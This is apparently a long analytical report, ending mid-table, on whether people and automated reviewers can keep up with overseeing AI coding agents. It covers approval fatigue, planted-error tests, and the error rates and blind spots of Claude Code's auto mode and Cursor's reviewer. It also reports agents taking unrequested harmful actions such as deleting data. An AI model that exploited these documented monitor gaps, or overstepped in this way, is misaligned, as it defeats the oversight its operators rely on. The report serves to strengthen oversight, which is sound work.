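| Commits (recorded sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects they worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 times |

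So commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with effort at the current one. If AI multiplies the earlier output by *A* and the effort at the next stage stays fixed, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is the weight of the earlier output in this stage, and σ is how easily that output can replace effort. If σ is above 1, plenty of code can largely make up for a lack of review, but if σ is near 0, it hardly helps. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. With an illustrative θ of one half, doubling the amount of code gives 21% more output at the next stage, and even unlimited code gives only 26% more.

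The estimate fits a human bottleneck, but it doesn't show that the bottleneck is review. Much of the drop in the table, from 17.3 times to 2.8, comes between lines of code and commits, before a developer opens a pull request for others to review. The later drop, from pull requests to releases, covers review but also design, coordination and the decision to publish. A release can also contain any number of changes, so a team that still releases once a month may be giving users much more each time.

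The model also assumes that AI output has no value until a person reviews it, unless AI has fully automated that stage. But at the firm that He and colleagues studied, nearly a third of pull requests received no human review. The firm merged 85% of all pull requests, so it must have merged at least half of the unreviewed ones.

Some limits may have nothing to do with developers. Demirer and colleagues found more new applications in several large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use of new applications during their first three months. If too few people want the software, adding reviewers would not help. The study's data cannot measure quality directly and don't cover software that companies build for internal use, where many agents work.

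### How far review is the bottleneck

Other studies of code review have found mixed results. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from all five agents it examined merged faster on average than those from people, but those from four of the agents drew more comments. The faster merges seem to contradict the longer reviews at the firm. One likely reason is that people give some agents simpler jobs, whereas He and colleagues compared changes by the same author and adjusted for size.

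Fast merging can also mean that nobody reviewed the code. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that 79% of the merged pull requests that people made with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. Some of these projects may have had nobody available to review, so the figure probably doesn't apply to companies.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no detected AI involvement, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with detected AI involvement. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a small number of very productive people account for it. A company might therefore learn more by looking at its busiest agent users than by comparing AI code with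 human code.

Human comments per thousand lines fell for both kinds of code, and the rate for code written without AI fell to about the rate for AI code. If reviewers are short of time, they may also be giving less attention to code that people wrote themselves. This is only suggestive, because comments per line could also have fallen if the code became wordier.

There is fairly good evidence of a shortage of reviewer attention at the one firm researchers could follow closely. The firm still merged twice as many changes per developer, because it let many of them through with a lighter check or no human check. Something is holding back releases across GitHub, but review is only one possible cause. A company could test whether review is a bottleneck by giving some teams more reviewer time for a few months and leaving others as they were. If the teams with more reviewer time finished more work,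 review had been holding them back. If reviewers only wrote more comments, the company would still learn how many problems they had been too busy to raise.

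## Do people still catch dangerous actions when they must approve many?

When reviewers at the firm that He and colleagues studied ran short of time, they gave most of the extra pull requests a lighter check. The study could not show how many errors this let through, because nobody had planted any. When Anthropic ran a planted-error test on approval prompts, most participants approved the planted error.

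### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

For this test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They took part in a coding study in a purpose-built environment and answered approval prompts as they worked. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

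Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command, while an automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The margin of error on the 13.6% is about two percentage points. Testers who saw the command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

Approval fatigue may explain only part of this fall, because the testers who had long sessions may have been less careful from the start. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Suppose half the testers are careful and refuse 30% of dangerous commands, the other half hurry and refuse 4%, and nobody tires. Early in a session, the average refusal rate is 17%. If the hurried testers get through so many more prompts that they make up 96% of the testers who pass 50 prompts, the average after that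 point is 5%. This example is extreme, but Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor timed the swap or whether anyone compared sessions of equal length.

Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, because about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. The testers weren't working in their own codebases, so a destructive command wouldn't have damaged anything of theirs, and some may have wanted to finish and get paid. Others may not have recognised the danger. Anthropic's post describes the participants as professional testers in the text, but as developers in a chart caption that Willison (2026) quotes.

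Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It published the test in the post announcing its own automated reviewer as the default, and didn't list the commands. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, still accepts the main point that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but he wants more independent confirmation of the company's claims about resisting attacks.

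Developers protecting their own code might be more careful than these testers. But even if they caught four times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss nearly half of them, and about 80% after 50 prompts. Their success rate would be far below the 90% that Chatrath and colleagues assumed for a different task, reviewing finished work.

### People catch more when bad requests are common

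An independent experiment gave a much better result. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94% of those the task required. Some of the misses were probably deliberate, since 30 of the 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

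In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested 80 volunteers on requests, half of which were unsafe. With a conventional prompt, the volunteers refused a little under half of the unsafe requests.

| Test | Unsafe or unwanted requests | Share that people refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One in a whole session | 13.6% |
| Yan | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
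| Hossain and colleagues | 6 of 12 | A little under half |

The tests differ in too many ways for the table to prove anything, but the pattern matches an older finding called the prevalence effect. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found this effect in people who label data. In one experiment, individual labellers missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of the items were targets.

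If the effect holds for approval prompts, people will catch a smaller share of dangerous actions as agents improve. Suppose an agent's dangerous requests drop from one in 100 to one in 1,000, and the share that people catch drops from 50% to 15%. In 10,000 prompts, the number of dangerous actions that get through falls from 50 to about 8.5, so the better agent is still much safer. But the number that people catch falls from 50 to about 1.5. At half a minute per prompt, the human time spent per catch rises from under two hours to about 56.

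Asking people less often may not make them read more carefully either. Another group in Yan's experiment first set standing rules for kinds of action, such as spending money. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but approved 67% of the unwanted actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. The comparison is imperfect because the rules determined which prompts each person saw.

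### What a 97% approval rate shows

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use, according to the August 2026 post. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93% in March 2026. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe commands, but thinks a rate this high suggests many users approve by reflex.

The approval rate alone can't show whether people catch dangerous actions because, like the override rate, it doesn't measure whether they refused the right requests. In Anthropic's earlier sample of agents' actions, only 0.8% were irreversible, so a reviewer who refused all of those and approved the rest would still approve more than 99%. At an approval rate of 97%, the 30 refusals in 1,000 prompts could include every dangerous command or none.

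Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they don't approve them automatically. A plan is written in ordinary language and concerns what the user wants, which the user knows best. Rejecting a plan may also just mean asking for a change to one step. The rejection rate is therefore an imperfect measure of attention, but it suggests that people engage more when they have something to contribute.

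The settings people choose are stronger evidence that they want to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without approval. Some rules are harmless, such as one that lets the agent tidy the layout of code, but Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can also delete files. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

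A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Some of these may have run in a sandbox, an isolated space where the agent can't reach anything valuable. In the others, careful reading couldn't catch a dangerous action because the user saw no prompts. A company that measures how well its reviewers answer prompts should also count the sessions without them.

### Reasons for approving without a close look

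Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. This was most common for access to the internet or connected tools (36%) and least common for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%). The answers are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general.

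General carelessness seems a poor explanation. Among developers who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approve some actions without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70%) than those who hadn't (43%). That gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more this way.

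Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without looking closely. This matters for a staged rollout because an organisation that gives an agent more autonomy may be counting on people to pay more attention to the remaining prompts.

Sometimes an approval prompt doesn't give the user enough information to judge whether an action is safe. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The request looks routine, but approving it permits everything in the script, which the prompt doesn't show. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of the 290 reports the paper analysed. In 80 of the reports, the user had switched prompts off or approved everything automatically.

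Approval prompts with more context seem to help. When Hossain and colleagues showed people the user's original instructions and the combined effect of the agent's earlier steps, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests instead of more than half. They also took about twice as long over each decision and approved slightly fewer of the safe requests. The sample was small, but the extra time is consistent with people reading the prompts. An organisation that improves its prompts should expect each one to add more to the oversight load.

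Two interview-based accounts differ on how much of this is fatigue. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people described checking less when the stakes were low or they felt confident in the AI, which can be a sensible use of limited time. Some also noticed only afterwards that they had stopped checking. These cases look the same in an approval log, but the right remedy depends on which is more common, because breaks may help a tired reviewer but won't help one who has decided that a type of action isn't worth reading.

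### Vigilance at radar screens and in breast screening

Psychologists have studied this kind of lapse since the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes of a shift. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had air force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. They also got worse after half an hour. Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement, and regulators have used it to justify limiting how long people may screen airport baggage without a break.

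Most of the evidence comes from laboratories, where nobody suffers if a participant misses something. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) studied real work by following 360 experts who read the mammograms of more than a million women in England. The share of cancers that the experts found did not fall over the course of 200 cases read without a break of 20 minutes or more.

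The experts' average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mostly because of fewer false alarms. Without data on which women turned out to have cancer, a manager who saw only faster decisions and fewer objections might have wrongly concluded that the experts were getting careless.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also checked whether people with long sessions differ from the rest, a question Anthropic's test does not settle. They repeated the analysis using only sessions of at least a given length and found the same pattern each time. They also used data in which two experts had read the same cases in opposite orders, so easier cases late in a session could not explain the result. Anthropic could run the first check on its existing data.

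Mammogram readers have several advantages over a developer who answers approval prompts. They are specialists, set their own pace and breaks, and know that a missed cancer could kill someone. Reading mammograms is also their job, whereas approval prompts interrupt a developer's other work. The study shows that detection doesn't have to decline over a couple of hundred cases when targets are rare. This suggests that a separate team with time set aside for reviews could do better than developers who review between other tasks, though nobody seems to have tested that with agents.

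### Alert fatigue in clinics

Computer alerts to doctors are closer to approval prompts, because they also interrupt other work. In earlier studies, clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug alerts and similar warnings. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined more than three years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, including nearly 1.3 million reminders about care such as vaccinations.

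Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit. If that rate held, acceptance would fall by about two-thirds with three extra reminders. Acceptance fell a further 10% with each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that a clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.

Contrary to expectations, clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, and acceptance of new reminders did not decline over the following months. For this group, the number of reminders that arrived together seems to have mattered more than total work or time. The study compared clinicians without changing the reminders they received. It also measured acceptance rather than mistakes, so clinicians may have been right to ignore some reminders.

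For agents, the result suggests that limiting total reviewer hours is not enough. If two teams each spend an hour a day on approvals, but one gets five prompts per task and the other gets fifty, the second may well read each prompt less carefully. A stage gate could therefore also limit prompts per session. The easiest improvement seems to be removing repeated prompts, for example by asking once for permission to run a particular test instead of every time the agent runs it.

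### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

If people read less carefully the more they are asked, sending them more actions could let more danger through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this into a simple model, building on earlier research about when software should defer to a person. A reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of *C* reviews. After that, each further review lowers reliability by 0.02, down to a floor of 0.2. For the review numbered *n*,

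reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

If capacity *C* is 25, the 40th review is 15 past capacity, so its reliability is 1 − 0.3, or 70%. Reliability falls to 20% at the 65th review and stays there.

Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents. An automated reviewer gave each action a risk score, and those above a threshold went to a human reviewer. A low threshold sends nearly every action to the human, who tires as they review, while a high one lets more of the dangerous actions run without human review. The safest threshold was between these extremes.

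| Capacity *C* | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan simulated fatigue instead of measuring it in people, and says the result follows from that assumption. The 125 actions also don't resemble an ordinary working day, because most were hard cases and two-thirds needed approval or blocking. Turan labelled the actions alone. When three AI personas labelled the same set, one judged 87 of the actions safe and another only 45, so the number of dangerous actions is open to dispute.

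The result also depends on the order of reviews. In the model, an extra review never harms the reviews before it, and even an exhausted reviewer catches a fifth of the danger, so if the reviewer took the riskiest actions first, escalating more could only help. Escalating everything does worse because harmless actions come before dangerous ones and use up the reviewer's attention. An organisation can sort finished work by risk before people check it, but approval prompts arrive whenever the agent needs them, so the main option there is to send fewer harmless ones.

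The effect could be larger in a realistic stream of prompts. Suppose there are 500 actions in a day, one of them dangerous, and the human reviewer has *C* = 25. If the reviewer sees all 500, they have about a 27% chance of catching the dangerous one. If an automated reviewer escalates only 50 actions and includes the dangerous one nine times out of ten, the chance rises to about 78%. But a human reviewer who stayed reliable for all 500, like an extreme version of the mammogram readers, would catch it every time if everything were escalated. The best share to escalate therefore depends on how real reviewers tire, and no one has yet published a good curve for that.

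Anthropic's test gives two points on such a curve at best. They suggest that Turan's starting point of 100% is too high, as he says himself, because even the testers who encountered the dangerous command early caught it about 17% of the time.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Fatigue passes with rest, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that people who oversee agents also lose skills over time. They build on a 1983 paper in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared in the rare cases when the operator must step in.

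They argue that users of agents have to pursue their own goals while supervising a system that produces more than anyone can read. Users start to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. As users do less of the work themselves, they lose the knowledge they would need to spot a mistake. If developers then treat approvals from tired users as signs of success in training, models may learn to produce confident summaries that people approve quickly, whether or not the work is good.

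Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that judging a page of search results is much easier than following a plan while an agent carries it out, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This reply seems only partly convincing. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt the agent more often than new ones, which may be a form of adaptation. Much of the evidence for lost skills comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, or from people's own reports. It is too early to say how large the effect is for people who supervise agents.

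Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the second objection, that better tools and explanations will solve the problem. But they point out that an explanation can be wrong or can make people trust the agent too much, and that no interface prevents the fatigue of a long session. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues fits this view, since the best prompt cut unsafe approvals by more than half but still left about a quarter.

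The third objection is that well-aligned agents will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such agents, that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now, and that training on human preferences can't replace oversight if the people giving the feedback have stopped paying attention.

Mitchell and colleagues propose planted errors, enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular work without the agent to keep skills fresh. They would also separate the reviewer from anyone who benefits when the agent's work goes through. This would help, because a developer who wants a feature finished has a reason to approve. But when Claude Code stops, it usually needs someone who knows the project, and that is often the same developer. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that managers could use data from monitoring reviewers to judge employees'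 performance.

All of these measures take working time, so they reduce reviewer capacity at first. They also work on different timescales. A month-long pilot can reveal fatigue within a session if its sessions are as long as those in the full rollout, but it can't reveal a loss of skill that happens over a year. To detect that loss, an organisation would have to repeat the planted-error test with the same reviewers long after widening the rollout.

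## Can automated reviewers take over the load?

In the tester study, people refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on. Anthropic tested an automated reviewer on the same commands, and it blocked the same share throughout. The reviewer is part of Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most approval prompts. Auto mode is a good case for studying how much of the oversight load software can take over, because Anthropic has released it in stages and published how it works and how often it errs.

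### How auto mode reviews an action

Suppose the online shop's agent reads the code, fixes the discount bug, then tries to delete some old database backups because the disk is full. Reading code and editing the project's own files are routine, so auto mode's rules allow both. The deletion goes to the automated reviewer, a separate Claude model.

As Anthropic explained in March 2026, the reviewer starts with a fast yes-or-no check, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. Most actions pass. If the check flags the deletion, the model looks again, this time reasoning through the case. Auto mode blocks the deletion only if this slower check also finds it dangerous.

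After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route, such as compressing old log files instead, usually without involving a person. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Isolated false alarms would almost never trigger this fallback. If the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions at random, a session of 600 actions would average two or three false alarms, but the chance of three in a row at any point would be about one in 26,000. Three blocks in a row therefore probably have a common cause. The agent may keep trying something it shouldn't do, or the reviewer may lack information about the company's systems. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the current documentation, gives missing information as the usual reason.

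The reviewer sees the user's messages and the actions the agent is trying to take. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and removes the contents of files and web pages because they may contain planted instructions. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel job 123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked that number up or invented it. But when Anthropic included the removed material, the reviewer was worse at catching agents that overstepped. When the reviewer saw only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

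### The error rates from March 2026

Anthropic measured the false positive rate on real actions by its employees' agents. It measured the false negative rate, the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer lets through, on two other sets.

| Test set | Error | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | Dangerous action let through | 6.6% | 17% |
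| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Dangerous action let through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes about 95% of the false alarms, but it also clears some actions that the fast check was right to flag. Anthropic accepted missing more dangerous actions in return for fewer interruptions. If a person spent half a minute judging each false alarm, 10,000 actions would require about seven hours of work with the fast check alone and 20 minutes with both.

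The 17% is the most relevant of these figures and the least certain. It corresponds to about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also include only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards. They leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which an automated reviewer may also find harder to catch.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. When a user asks an agent to tidy up, for example, it is hard to judge how much they have agreed to. Anthropic tried rewriting the reviewer's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

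*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test of auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, which found a false negative rate of 81%. The researchers attribute the difference from the 17% to a different workload and don't treat the two figures as contradictory. A company whose staff often give vague instructions could have a rate somewhere between the two, and would have to test the reviewer on its own requests to find out.

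Anthropic described auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping permission checks altogether, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reads every prompt.

### How far the August results go

By August, Anthropic was comparing auto mode with the typical user, who approves nearly everything. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, a result that doesn't depend on how hard people were trying in the tester study. However, it still let through one in nine, even though Anthropic describes these commands as clearly dangerous.

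The study's counts suggest that its testers would have added little as a second check behind auto mode, raising the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Auto mode allowed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and testers refused only six of those, or about 5%. They refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked and approved the other 800. Perhaps some commands looked less dangerous to both the testers and auto mode. Careful specialists might add much more, but the study didn't include any.

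Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session for harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

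This comparison is observational, because sessions weren't randomly assigned to a mode. Auto mode wasn't yet the default, so users had chosen it. People may stay with manual approval when they work on live systems, as Anthropic advises for high-stakes changes. Those sessions would contain more chances to do serious harm, which could make manual approval look worse even if both kinds of review worked equally well. But auto mode sessions tend to run longer, which gives an agent more opportunities to go wrong and could bias the comparison the other way.

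How Anthropic selected sessions could matter as much. Suppose each mode has 10,000 sessions, six of them with serious harm. In manual mode, the safety systems flag 100 sessions, including those six, so 6% of flagged sessions involve serious harm. In auto mode, they flag the six and 244 others, 150 more in total, because the reviewer blocked something in those extra sessions. The share falls to 2.4%, though the amount of harm is the same. Anthropic doesn't say what caused a session to be flagged or how many sessions it graded. The result fits the claim that auto mode prevents harm, but it is much weaker evidence than the tester study, where both faced the same commands.

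Apollo Research, which studies AI safety, was one of two outside companies that ran further tests for Anthropic. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information about the systems it was protecting, and the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. This is good evidence that the improvement extends to new attacks, though Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

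Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. This result provides little evidence about how well the reviewer works, because attacks on the same models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average when permission checks were bypassed. At that rate, 720 attempts without a reviewer would produce fewer than one success on average. Automated review had a clearer effect in OpenAI's Codex, where it reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%.

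### Auto mode's own staged release

Auto mode reached users in steps over about eight months. The table draws on Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, its release notes (Anthropic, 2026; Anthropic), and the August announcement with its later update. Mint's *Anthropic turns Claude Code’s auto mode on by default* gives the month of the first step, and Hall (2026), in *PSA*, confirms the day the default changed.

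| When in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|
| March | Research preview on the Team plan, with Enterprise and API users to follow within days |
| June | Optional on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, after changing a setting |
| July | Available on those services without the setting |
| 14 August | Default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans |
| By early October | Default on every plan and cloud service, for people who use Claude Code in a terminal or in the VS Code editor |
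| Late October | Announced as the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans |

Enterprises came later than other users in both of the last large steps. In August, Anthropic left auto mode optional for them so that administrators could review it, and planned to make it their default within about a month. According to the documentation, that change is tied to a version of Claude Code that, judging by Anthropic's release log, came out before 6 October. For the other Claude apps, Anthropic promised to email enterprise administrators before the default changes.

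Some exceptions remained in November. Organisations with a special configuration for US health privacy law still start in manual mode, as do runs without a person present. In those runs, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless someone has arranged the approval beforehand. On 6 November, Anthropic also tightened the rule for some customers who had switched off usage reporting. If Anthropic's servers can't check an action, Claude Code now asks the user or refuses, instead of falling back on a built-in reviewer.

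The rollout was fairly careful. Anthropic made auto mode available before making it the default, and published test results before the August step. But it didn't publish a stage gate, so outsiders can't tell what result would have stopped the rollout. It tested whether auto mode did at least as well as an average user clicking through prompts, which is a low bar because that user refuses only about one dangerous command in seven.

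The October step also widened the range of tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that the published data cover only Claude Code, although it used the findings to strengthen auto mode in its other products. An agent that handles email and calendars will face different dangers and different kinds of vague request, so its error rates could be higher or lower than those for code.

### Cursor's automated reviewer

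Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, has a similar system called Auto-review, which is now the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and that the user is interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats. Rules and isolated environments handle most actions before they reach the reviewer.

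They compare this with some enterprise customers who previously had roughly 40% of actions blocked. The 40% and the 7% aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of actions at certain companies and the second is a share of chats among all users of Auto-review. The 4% isn't comparable with the 40% either, because it counts only the actions that reach the reviewer. Interruptions may well have fallen a great deal, but we can't tell from these figures by how much.

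Unlike Anthropic's reviewer, Cursor's can open files before it decides, because a command that runs a script can be safe or dangerous depending on the script. This gives the reviewer more information but also exposes it to whatever the files contain. Gomes and McPeak don't report how often it lets dangerous actions through, so it's unclear which design is safer. They tested it on 6,122 labelled cases from the company's own use, plus synthetic dangerous ones, and a false negative rate from that set would be more informative than the block rate.

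### The cases that still reach people

Automated review reduces interruptions. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. At Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, about 10% of session records since mid-May contained a block, and many of those blocks probably never reached a person. OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents also left few cases for people, with roughly seven alerts a day.

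The cases that do reach people are likely to be harder than the average approval prompt. A person can check a request to run a familiar test at a glance, but a case in which the automated reviewer has blocked an agent three times may have a long history. The person has to work out what the agent was trying to do, why it was blocked and whether the blocks were justified. Multiplying the new number of prompts by the old half-minute per prompt would therefore underestimate the load.

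The rest of the load may even grow. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. In the planner's example, 25% more tasks would add 20 minutes of supervision to each developer's day, twice what they save on prompts. (The users who chose auto mode may have been more productive anyway, so the real increase could be smaller.)

Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without asking for clarification, so the developer answers fewer questions. But if Claude guesses wrongly whether customers may combine discount codes, the developer finds out only in the final review, when the mistake takes longer to correct.

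### Setting the policy

Someone also has to configure the reviewer to match what the organisation allows. By default, auto mode trusts the project the agent is working on and treats everything else as external. An administrator can list the company's own servers and storage as trusted, add actions to block, and make exceptions. If the list of trusted systems is too short, the reviewer keeps blocking ordinary work, and if it is too long, data may go where it shouldn't.

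The customers Vorwerck interviewed had each reserved some actions for people. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, ban the most dangerous commands outright. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. One Gusto engineer switches out of auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each action himself. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the product, but their limits seem sensible, and they cover irreversible actions, for which a later check comes too late.

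A user can also state a limit in conversation, such as "don't publish until I've looked". The reviewer follows this instruction, but the software may drop it when shortening a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for limits that must be guaranteed.

Policies need testing as well as writing. The team at Cursor ran the same cases repeatedly, and if the reviewer allowed a case six times and blocked it four times, they usually found that the policy was unclear. When they changed the policy, they also had to relabel the test cases. This work takes much less effort than approving actions because it doesn't grow with every task, but it comes back with each new tool or type of task.

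### Auditing what the reviewer allowed

Users can see a list of recently blocked actions, but to find dangerous actions that the reviewer allowed, someone has to read some of the allowed ones. Random checks find very few. In the planning example, the company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, ten of them dangerous. With the March error rates, auto mode blocks about eight of the ten and allows nearly two, along with more than 99,000 harmless actions. An auditor who reads 1,000 allowed actions a day at random would come across a dangerous one about every two months.

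Human reviewers may find more dangerous actions by reading those that the fast check flagged and the slower check then cleared. On the 52 real cases, the fast check missed 6.6% and both checks together missed 17%, so more than half of the misses came from this group. In the example, the group contains about 8,100 actions a day, one of which is dangerous. Reading 1,000 of these a day would turn up a dangerous action about every eight days and, at five seconds each, would take under an hour and a half a day.

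The estimate is rough because it depends on so few cases, and it assumes that the auditor recognises the danger on sight. The company would also need records of which actions the fast check had flagged. But unlike people who answer prompts, auditors have no agent waiting for them and can take breaks. They can't prevent the damage, so an audit is mainly useful for correcting the policy and showing whether the miss rate is rising.

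### When the agent and the reviewer make the same mistake

An automated reviewer adds the most protection when its mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. Suppose an agent attempts something dangerous once in 10,000 actions. If the reviewer misses 17% of these attempts, one gets through about every 59,000 actions. If the reviewer misses 60% because it misjudges most of the situations in which the agent errs, one gets through about every 17,000 actions.

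In Claude Code, the agent and its reviewer are both Claude models. The reviewer ran on Sonnet 4.6 in March and later on Sonnet 5 by default, and it can run on the same model as the agent if its default is unavailable. Two models with similar training may well misread a vague request in the same way. Hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer prevents the agent from persuading it, but doesn't stop the reviewer from reaching the same wrong conclusion on its own.

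The 17% figure already includes some of this effect, because the 52 cases were real mistakes by Claude agents. This may be one reason the figure is higher than the 5.7% for synthetic cases. But it applies to the models of March 2026. A new agent model may make different mistakes, which the same reviewer may miss. An organisation would need to repeat the test whenever the agent model or the reviewer model changes.

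A shared reviewer can also become unavailable to many agents at once. Anthropic can switch auto mode off from its own servers, and new sessions then start with manual prompts. For the developers in the planner's example, this adds only ten minutes of work a day. It matters more to people who have arranged their work around auto mode. One Nuro engineer usually runs three or four sessions in parallel, and once started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. With manual prompts, that agent would have stopped at its first request for approval and waited for him until morning.

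## Does staged release lower the risk of overwhelming human oversight?

Automated reviewers can take over many approvals, but hard cases and finished work still reach people, so an organisation has to decide how fast to add agents. Nobody seems to have published a study that compares the oversight load under staged and immediate release. The closest work is frameworks such as *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), which recommends a sequence for introducing software that controls agents. The company first logs the agents' actions without blocking any, then compares the software's decisions with what reviewers already do. Next it enforces narrow rules for well-understood actions, and it widens enforcement only once it understands the review load. This advice is sensible, but it isn't evidence that companies which follow it avoid overload, so the case for staging still rests mostly on argument.

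### The case for a small first stage

Suppose the online shop wants to give its bug-fixing agent to 200 developers and starts with 20. The smaller start may protect its reviewers for four reasons, each of which depends on a condition.

| What a small stage does | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Limits harm while problems come to light | No single agent can do enormous damage |
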